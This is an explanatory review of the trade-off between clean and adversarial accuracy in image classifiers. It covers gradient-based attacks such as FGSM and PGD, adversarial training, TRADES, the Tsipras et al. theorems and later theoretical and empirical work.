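# The robustness–accuracy trade-off in deep networks: whether moderate regularisation can improve both

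## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and regularisation

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". The best ones are deep neural networks, which are stacks of simple mathematical layers. Training adjusts the layers' weights until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. A well-known weakness of these networks is that someone with access to one can change the label it gives a picture by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Networks can be trained to resist such alterations, but they then usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists this loss of accuracy among the field's difficulties. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable, and in particular about whether a small amount of this training, or of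 some related constraint on training, can make a network more accurate on both ordinary and altered pictures.

### Adversarial examples

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for such altered inputs. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that a network called GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. The network's label changed from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3% (Zhang and Li, 2018, *Adversarial Examples*). The two pictures look identical. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the pattern is too faint for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The same paper notes that the definition covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake,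 even if the change is visible.

Goodfellow and colleagues computed the pattern from the network itself. Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input records, for every pixel, whether brightening it would raise the loss or lower it. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

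$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights.

Such small changes work because their effects add up. In Zhang and Li's example of a linear classifier with only ten inputs, shifting each input by 0.5 in the worst direction raises the total score from −3 to 2 and the probability of the class from about 5% to 88%. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, so a far smaller shift per pixel can have the same effect. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its positive and negative shifts mostly cancel. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, note that most networks in practical use change their answers only under very strong random noise.

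### Two accuracies and a budget

*Clean accuracy*, also called standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly after the worst perturbation an attack finds within a stated limit. That limit is the *perturbation budget*, ε, and it needs a way of measuring size. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \delta_k^2}$$

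The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 on the much larger ImageNet. A budget of 8/255 allows each pixel value to move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. RobustBench also has an ℓ2 track for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not equally severe, because each image has 3,072 values and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

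Training works with losses rather than accuracies, and each accuracy has its counterpart. In the notation of Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, the expected loss over a data distribution D is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

and the expected worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

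If L simply counts a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0, these become the clean and robust error rates.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted perturbations include leaving the input unchanged. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang et al. (2019) express robust error as the sum of clean error and "boundary error", the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its predicted label changes. A network can therefore gain robust accuracy by misclassifying fewer clean inputs or by keeping its decision boundary further from the data.

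A robust accuracy figure means very little without its perturbation budget. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network that scores 92.08% on clean images, 86.44% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 66.69% at 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Nobody can find the exact worst perturbation for a large network in reasonable time, so researchers approximate it with an attack. The usual choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned into the basis of both training and testing. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

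1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel now differs from its original value by more than ε, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

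$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that PGD comes close to the worst case gradient-based methods can find, though it can't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation. Measured accuracy also depends on the number of steps. One of their CIFAR-10 networks scored 56.1% against the single-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, so researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

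*Adversarial training* puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, computes the loss on the perturbed images, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The next batch needs fresh perturbations, because the network has changed. The whole procedure approximates a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

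Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness steps and seven PGD steps of size 2, and it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. The same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy as a *standard network*, one trained only on unmodified inputs. They also found that small networks trained against strong attacks learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label.

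### Regularisation and its strength

A *regulariser* is anything added to training that favours simpler or smoother functions. In its textbook form it is a penalty added to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Ω measures whatever the designer wants less of, and λ, the *regularisation strength*, sets how much it counts. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes. At a very large λ it swamps the loss, and the network stops fitting the data. The original purpose of regularisation had nothing to do with attackers. A network can fit accidents of its training set that don't recur in new data, and a moderate λ often raises clean accuracy by discouraging that. Five kinds matter for what follows:

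- *Weight decay* penalises the sum of the squared weights.
- *Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so that the output does not depend too heavily on any one of them.
- A *gradient penalty* penalises the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, the same quantity that the fast gradient sign method exploits.
- *TRADES*, the method of Zhang and colleagues, penalises the difference between the network's predictions on a clean image and on a perturbed copy.
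- *Weak adversarial examples* are training inputs perturbed within a small budget, and the size of that budget plays the part of λ.

The notation for TRADES can trip up a reader. Zhang and colleagues divide their penalty by λ, so in their paper a larger λ means weaker regularisation. Later work often writes β for 1/λ, and *SORA* (2026) gives the recommended CIFAR-10 setting as β = 6. With β the objective is

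$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are.

It may seem odd to count adversarial examples as a regulariser, since they change the data and add no penalty. The simplest case shows the connection. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights w and labels of +1 or −1, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the worst-case loss exactly. It comes to

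$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\big)\Big)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on the worst perturbation therefore amounts to penalising large weights, with ε as the strength. The penalty differs from ordinary weight decay in one respect: it fades once the classifier gets an example right by a wide margin. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that for a model that already fits its training data poorly, adversarial training only makes the fit worse. For deep networks no such exact formula exists, but surveys such as Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, likewise treat "adversarial regularisation" as a family of methods, with TRADES in it.

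Different kinds of regularisation affect robustness differently. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that dropout and other generic regularisers did not make networks significantly less vulnerable to adversarial examples. The claim that regularisation improves robustness is therefore too broad to test unless it specifies the regulariser and its strength.

### What "trade-off" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different claims.

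One claim is that no classifier can have both high clean and high robust accuracy on a given kind of data. This would be a property of the data, so no training method could get round it. In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, and the labels alternate from strip to strip. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no clean errors, but every input lies within ε of a strip with the opposite label, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues proved a related conflict for a different artificial distribution. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that photographs do not behave like either example, since people recognise the perturbed pictures perfectly well.

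A different claim is that the networks researchers train are not both accurate and robust. This observation could hold even where such a classifier exists, because the network might be too small, the training set too limited or the training method poor. At the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured 92.20% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy for a standard network, against 79.57% and 41.93% after adversarial training. These results are for two networks, and a third might do better than either.

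"Trade-off" can also mean that strengthening a given method moves the two accuracies in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues showed this for TRADES on CIFAR-10. As β rose from 0.1 to 5, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72% and robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. This is solid evidence about that range of strengths, but both accuracies could still rise at first between zero and the weakest setting tried, and diverge later.

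Tsipras and colleagues tested adversarial training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), clean accuracy rose from 99.31% to 99.36% and robust accuracy from 29.45% to 95.05%. The clean gain amounts to five images in a test set of 10,000, which could easily be chance. With a budget of 0.3, clean accuracy dropped to 97.37%. On CIFAR-10, even their smallest ℓ∞ budget, 2/255, lowered clean accuracy by about two and a half points.

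### Joint gains and their baselines

A *joint gain* is a result in which clean and robust accuracy are both higher than those of a named baseline. Whether a result qualifies therefore depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues reported 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for TRADES with β = 1. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.30% and 47.04%, with robust accuracy measured under the same 20-step attack. TRADES is a joint gain over that network, but not over a standard network of the same design, which reached 95.29% on clean images, more than six points higher than TRADES.

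Recent papers often use an adversarially trained baseline. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report higher clean and robust accuracy than four common adversarial training methods. This result is useful to anyone who has already decided to train adversarially, but it doesn't show that making a network more robust can improve its clean accuracy over standard training.

How much clean accuracy a robust network appears to lose or gain depends on which standard network it is compared with. Bunzel found that the RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 average 12.01 points less clean accuracy than the best standard network on record, but only 7.59 points less than standard networks with the same or a similar architecture. The choice also matters when the gains are small. Goodfellow and colleagues reported one of the earliest gains in both clean and robust accuracy, on MNIST.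 Adversarial training reduced a large network's clean error to 0.782% and its error under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Without adversarial training, the same large network had a clean error of 1.14%, but a smaller one with dropout had already reached 0.94%. Roughly half of the apparent clean gain disappears if the smaller network is the baseline. The robust figures also come from a single-step attack that later researchers consider weak.

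Researchers give three answers to whether a network can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict between them can come from the data. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found a matching pattern across 18 ImageNet networks, where smaller perturbations tended to fool the more accurate ones. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the conflict need not be inherent, because it can arise from learning with finite data even when an accurate and robust classifier exists. Others claim more specifically that mild regularisation, such as a small gradient penalty or training on weak adversarial examples, can raise both accuracies above those of a standard network.

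## The proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict

Tsipras and colleagues based their proof on an artificial data set simple enough to analyse exactly. The most accurate classifier for it combines many weakly predictive features, and an attacker who can change every feature slightly can make them all favour the wrong answer. The argument holds for any classifier, regardless of its design or how much data it was trained on.

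### The data model

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The feature x₁ matches the label with probability p, which Tsipras and colleagues set to 0.95 in their running example. The other d features are normal random variables with variance 1, and their means are shifted towards the label by a small amount η. Each of these features is almost useless for predicting the label on its own. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.

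Averaging the other d features keeps the mean at ηy but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√d. A classifier that returns the sign of this average is therefore right with probability Φ(η√d), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example, η = 0.03 = 3/√d, so the accuracy is Φ(3), or 99.9%. This is higher than the 95% from using x₁ alone, even though the classifier ignores x₁.

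An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of ε = 2η can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 0.1%. In the example, each feature moves by 0.06, which is small compared with its standard deviation of 1. The same budget can't change the sign of x₁, because that would take a shift of at least 1.

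### Why no classifier escapes

The averaging classifier is a crude one, and a cleverer rule might be expected to resist. Theorem 2.1 rules that out. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution, then against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

(Here δ is the clean error rate, not a perturbation.)

The proof needs only one fixed attack, the one that subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. A real adversary may do better, so accuracy against this attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Two numbers describe any classifier well enough. Let a be its error rate on clean inputs where x₁ is right, and b its error rate on clean inputs where x₁ is wrong. Its overall clean error is then

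$$pa + (1-p)b \;\le\; \delta .$$

Consider what the attack does to an input where x₁ is right. The weak features now point to the wrong class while x₁ points to the true one. Clean inputs with a wrong x₁ contain the same disagreement, and on those the classifier sided with x₁ at rate b. Siding with x₁ was a mistake there and is correct here, so the classifier survives the attack at rate b. Where x₁ is wrong to begin with, the attacked input looks in every respect like an ordinary member of the other class, and the classifier names the true label only at rate a. Adding the two cases gives

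$$\text{accuracy under attack} = pb + (1-p)a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(pa + (1-p)b\big) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The middle step uses p ≥ ½, which makes 1 − p no larger than p²/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier with 1% clean error is most robust if it makes all its errors on the 5% of inputs where x₁ is wrong. It can then follow x₁ in a fifth of the cases where x₁ and the other features disagree, which gives it a robust accuracy of a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

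The bound also shows that robustness requires a smaller loss of clean accuracy than the figures suggest. A classifier that uses x₁ alone scores 95% on both clean and robust accuracy, so giving up about five points of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy by 95 points. Under the theorem, clean accuracy never has to fall below p. Both accuracies can reach 99% at p = 0.99, and they no longer conflict at p = 1.

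### How large the adversary has to be

Theorem 2.1 covers budgets of 2η and above. Smaller budgets matter for the question of mild regularisation, and the same model gives the answer. Against a budget ε the worst attack on the averaging classifier shifts the average by ε, so its robust accuracy is

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{d}\,(\eta - \epsilon)\big).$$

The table shows the results for η = 3/√d and p = 0.95. It also includes a mixed classifier, which takes the sign of the average plus (2/√d)x₁, and the classifier that uses x₁ alone. The figures for the mixed classifier assume that d is very large.

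| Budget ε | Average of weak features | Average plus some weight on x₁ | x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.9% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| η/3 | 97.7% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| 2η/3 | 84.1% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| η | 50.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| 2η | 0.1% | 15.1% | 95.0% |

When ε is η/3, clean and robust accuracy hardly conflict. The averaging classifier beats x₁ alone on both until ε reaches about 0.45η. Even at η/3, the rule that maximises robust accuracy differs slightly from the one that maximises clean accuracy, but using it lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.02 points.

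When ε reaches η, the adversary can shift the mean of every weak feature to zero. This erases the weak features' information about the label and leaves only x₁, so no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy. The mixed classifier still comes close to that limit while keeping 99.2% clean accuracy. The steep loss comes between η and 2η, where the weak features go from uninformative to misleading. The model therefore supports a conflict between accuracy and robustness to strong adversaries, but gives almost no reason to expect one when the adversary is weak.

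### What ordinary training picks

A classifier with 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy exists in this model, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. Tsipras and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2.2 for a support vector machine with weight decay tuned so that the weights have length 1. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose loss on an example is zero once the example lies on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. If η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, minimising the ordinary loss over the whole distribution gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η. Minimising the adversarial loss instead gives clean and robust accuracy of p for any perturbation budget ε below 1.

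The proof starts from symmetry. The weak features are interchangeable, so the best solution gives them equal weights, and their scaled sum

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

acts as one strong feature with mean 4y and variance 1 when η = 4/√d. Suppose the classifier gave z a weight below 1/√2. Whenever x₁ was wrong, z would too often fail to outweigh it, and the expected loss would exceed 0.016(1 − p). Putting all the weight on z brings the loss below 0.0004. The second figure is the smaller one as long as p ≤ 0.975, which is where that odd condition comes from. The trained classifier therefore follows z, and an adversary that reverses z controls it.

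Regularising this classifier didn't help, because a penalty on squared weights favours the fragile solution. Spreading weight over many features keeps the sum of squares low. The worst ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights. With all the weight on z that sum is √d, so an attack of size 2η lowers a score that averages 4 by 8. Adversarial training penalises this sum. A unit of weight on a weak feature raises the average score by η but lets the attack lower it by ε, so at ε ≥ 2η the feature isn't worth using and its weight goes to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same ℓ1 term in logistic regression.

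Tsipras and colleagues also conclude that attacks can carry over from one network to another. Every classifier that ordinary training produces on this distribution relies on the same weak features, so one perturbation will fool them all.

### Non-robust features, and a test on handwritten digits

Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature. They call the weak features *non-robust* because, although these predict the label, a perturbation within the budget can reverse them. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget. The weak features are non-robust at 2η but still predict the label at η/3.

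*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) counts any learned property, such as "cat ears", as a feature, so a feature in a photograph need not be a single pixel. It describes non-robust features as patterns that look like noise when isolated and that people generally can't recognise. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarises two findings about them. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that trained networks depend substantially on non-robust features, and Li and Li established in 2025 that robust features carry a stronger signal while non-robust ones are more numerous. This resembles the toy model, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

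Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same arrangement in MNIST, using a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Its features were the 784 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and the ℓ∞ budget was ε = 0.2. By the arithmetic above, a pixel should help a robust classifier only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε. Consistent with this, adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, while standard training gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels.

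| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, test set | 92.10% | 70.05% |
| Robust accuracy, test set | 14.95% | 74.65% |
| Clean accuracy, training set | 98.38% | 94.05% |
| Robust accuracy, training set | 13.69% | 76.05% |
| ‖w‖₁ | 41.08 | 13.69 |

The adversarially trained classifier's reported test accuracies, 74.65% under attack and 70.05% on clean images, can't both be right, because robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The figure 13.69 also appears in two unrelated places, possibly because of a copying error. If the two test accuracies were swapped, the conclusion would still hold. The training-set figures show the same pattern without the contradiction, with clean accuracy falling by about four points and robust accuracy rising by about 62. But the 22-point fall in clean test accuracy, the most striking number in the table, is unreliable.

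In a further experiment without adversarial training, Tsipras and colleagues ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and trained an ordinary classifier on only the top ones. With few pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the table, because the experiment varies the features directly and keeps the training method fixed.

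They add a qualification that matters for regularisation. In a finite training set, some pixels correlate with the label by chance, just as a run of fair coin tosses rarely splits evenly, and a standard classifier gives weight to those pixels too. These pixels are non-robust and useless on new images, so discarding them makes a classifier more robust without reducing clean accuracy, and may even increase it. The theorems don't cover this case because they concern the full distribution, where every weak feature predicts the label.

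### What the theorems claim

Tsipras and colleagues claim to have proved that accuracy and robustness conflict for one distribution. They claim that more data would not remove the conflict, because even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error on that distribution, is not robust. They offer this only as a possible explanation for the accuracy that adversarially trained networks lose on real images, and they state that their construction assumes no classifier is both robust and more than 99% accurate.

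Tsipras and colleagues did not prove that photographs resemble the model in their proof. People seem to be an obvious counterexample to the conflict because they are both accurate and hard to fool, and the researchers offer two replies. First, people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks exploit brittle features that people ignore. Second, even where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks might still get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, and would lose that part if trained robustly. The second reply is safer, but it applies only to the networks researchers train and drops the claim that the conflict lies in the data.

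The theorems assume unlimited data, which also limits what they imply about joint gains. On any distribution, no regulariser can raise clean accuracy above that of a Bayes-optimal classifier, so a joint gain over that baseline is impossible. In practice, standard networks learn from finite data and fall short of this optimum. A regulariser that closes part of the gap could raise both clean and robust accuracy without contradicting either theorem.

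### Whether the attack changes the true label

Some early critics objected to the adversary used in the proof. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), for example, restates the model with a single weak feature and argues that an attack with ε ≥ 2η doesn't produce a proper adversarial example, because the altered input no longer belongs to its original class. A typical example with p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d supports this argument. Suppose x₁ is right and the adversary has reversed the weak features. For someone who knew the distribution but saw only the altered input, x₁ would favour the original label by 19 to 1, while the weak features would favour the other label by about 66 million to 1. The other label is then the sensible answer, but robust accuracy counts it as an error.

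*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) goes further and calls the trade-off an illusion when the perturbation changes the true label. It redefines adversarial risk to exclude such perturbations and proves that Bayes-optimal classifiers minimise both this risk and standard risk. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes a "corrupted-instance" loss, which compares the prediction with the label of the original input, from an "error-region" loss, which compares it with the label of the perturbed input. Tsipras and colleagues use the corrupted-instance loss, and every robust accuracy figure on a leaderboard is based on it too.

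The critics are right about the toy model, but their redefinition doesn't settle the question for photographs, because people supply the labels and give the same answer before and after a change of 8/255. If a photograph contains faint patterns that predict its label and that people don't notice, an attacker can reverse those patterns without changing the label. A classifier that uses them will gain clean accuracy and lose robust accuracy under either definition. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* concedes that its objection depends on its definition of an adversarial example.

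### Other distributions

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, still uses weak Gaussian features of this kind to explain the trade-off. Later theorists have examined how special the construction is and found that small changes to the distribution matter a great deal.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two round Gaussian clouds centred on +μ and −μ, with an ℓ2 adversary. If a share π of examples belongs to the positive class, the classifier with the best robust accuracy is

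$$\mathrm{sign}\Big( x^\top\mu\,\big(1 - \epsilon/\|\mu\|_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\Big)$$

for any ε below ‖μ‖₂. When the classes are equally common the last term vanishes, ε no longer affects the sign, and one classifier is best on both measures. When one class is rarer, the robust boundary moves towards it. In their example, with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a positive class of 20%, the boundary moves from 0.69 to 1.39 along the line joining the centres. By their formulas, clean accuracy falls from 88.8% to 86.3% and robust accuracy rises from 79.2% to 81.4%. No classifier of any kind avoids the choice, but it is a far milder one than in Theorem 2.1.

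The trade-off in the Tsipras model comes from features of unequal strength, not class imbalance, since its classes are equally common. For ℓ∞ adversaries, Dobriban and colleagues found that the best robust linear classifier shrinks every coordinate of the mean by ε and drops those that reach zero. In the Tsipras model, this would discard the weak features as soon as ε reached η.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, makes the role of unequal features precise for ℓ2 adversaries. With equally common classes, means ±μ and covariance matrix Σ, the best robust classifier has weights

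$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu ,$$

where τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the budget. This is the solution of a problem with an ℓ2 penalty of strength τ, so here robustness simply is regularisation. Clean accuracy suffers only if the signal μ is spread over directions with different variances. In round clouds it is not, which is why Dobriban and colleagues found no conflict there.

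To see the size of the effect, consider two features, one with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The second is weak but very consistent, so the classifier with the highest clean accuracy, 92.1%, gives it ten times the weight of the first. At τ = 1, which corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of about 0.51, the first feature has five times the weight of the second. Clean accuracy drops to 84.6%, and robust accuracy at that budget rises from 1.4% to 69.1%. Kumano found a less uniform effect on real images. In small transformers tested on pairs of classes, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet, but only from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256, where the difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

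In *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, Bahmani (2024) warns against generalising from Gaussian models, which are convenient to analyse, and looks for a condition for the trade-off that can be applied to any data. In classification, the clean error and robust error of a model sum to at least the share of inputs within ε of its decision boundary, because an input that close is either misclassified already or can be misclassified under attack. Robustness must therefore reduce accuracy whenever every nearly optimal classifier has a boundary close to much of the data. The bound is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' separation of clean error from boundary error, but it does not establish whether photographs meet the condition.

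Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, give a reason to think accuracy and robustness might not conflict for images. Images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels: the paper cites estimates of about 14 for MNIST, which has 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values. They analysed data with k hidden dimensions embedded in d visible ones and found that, as d grows, the boundary error of the Bayes-optimal classifier goes to zero if the embedding amplifies the hidden signal enough relative to the adversary's budget. For ℓ2 attacks in their simplest example, the budget only has to be small compared with √(d/k), because the signal is repeated across many pixels and an adversary with a limited total change can't reverse all the copies. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every pixel at once, so the same condition requires the budget to be small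 compared with 1/√k, however many pixels there are. The result is therefore much weaker for the attacks that most benchmarks use. It also doesn't make every classifier robust, since one that uses only a single pixel stays vulnerable in their model.

A classifier can also lose clean accuracy without gaining robustness. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples of distributions with several optimally robust classifiers whose clean accuracies differ. Part of an observed trade-off could therefore come from training that produces one of the less accurate ones.

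Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) make the most recent attempt to limit the conflict, in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They consider two classes with continuous, overlapping densities and allow classifiers of any shape. They prove that the boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the Bayes-optimal boundary, and within a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. They contrast this with the Tsipras result, which they describe as being about linear classifiers. That description fits Tsipras's Theorem 2.2 but not Theorem 2.1, which covers every classifier.

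The two results are still compatible. The feature x₁ takes only two values, so the Tsipras distribution falls outside the assumptions of Morris and colleagues. More importantly, a boundary that moves a short distance can still cross most of the data. In the Tsipras model, a typical input lies about η from the averaging classifier's boundary in ℓ∞ distance, and the adversary's budget is 2η, so a guarantee that the boundary moves by at most some multiple of ε does not rule out a conflict there. The guarantee becomes informative when ε is small compared with the distance between the data and the boundary, and in that range the Tsipras model has almost no conflict either. For finite data, the guarantee also needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d). For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ε^(−1.5d) has more than 6,900 digits.

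## What comparisons of published models show, from 2018 to 2026

The theorems leave open whether the same conflict occurs with photographs. Researchers can look for it by checking whether the more accurate of the networks already published are easier to fool. This requires no new training, but the networks differ in many ways besides accuracy.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

Su and colleagues, in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 standard networks from 2012 to 2017 that had entered the ImageNet challenge or set records on its data. The networks belong to seven architecture families: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet. Their clean accuracy ranges from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet.

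Su and colleagues measured *distortion*, the size of the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded, rather than accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget. They drew 1,000 random images from the validation set, dropped the ones a network misclassified, and searched over the attack's settings for the smallest change that worked. They measured ℓ∞ distortion with an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, close to PGD, and ℓ2 distortion with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the length of the perturbation directly. Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image, whereas the single-step fast gradient sign method reached its target less than 3% of the time. They also computed CLEVER scores, which are statistical estimates of a lower bound on the distortion, for 100 of the images as a check that needs no attack.

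In the main runs, the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random. That takes a larger perturbation than producing any wrong label, so these distances are larger than those that determine robust accuracy. None of these networks would do well on a modern benchmark, so the comparison is about how large a perturbation it takes to fool networks that are all fragile. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists a standard ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 4/255.

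### The distortion law

Su and colleagues found that distortion fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the error rate:

$$\ell_\infty\ \text{distortion} = \big[\,2.9\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 6.2\,\big]\times 10^{-2}$$

For AlexNet, with 56.9% accuracy, and NASNet, with 82.7%, this gives

$$[2.9\ln(0.431)+6.2]\times10^{-2} \approx 0.038, \qquad [2.9\ln(0.173)+6.2]\times10^{-2} \approx 0.011.$$

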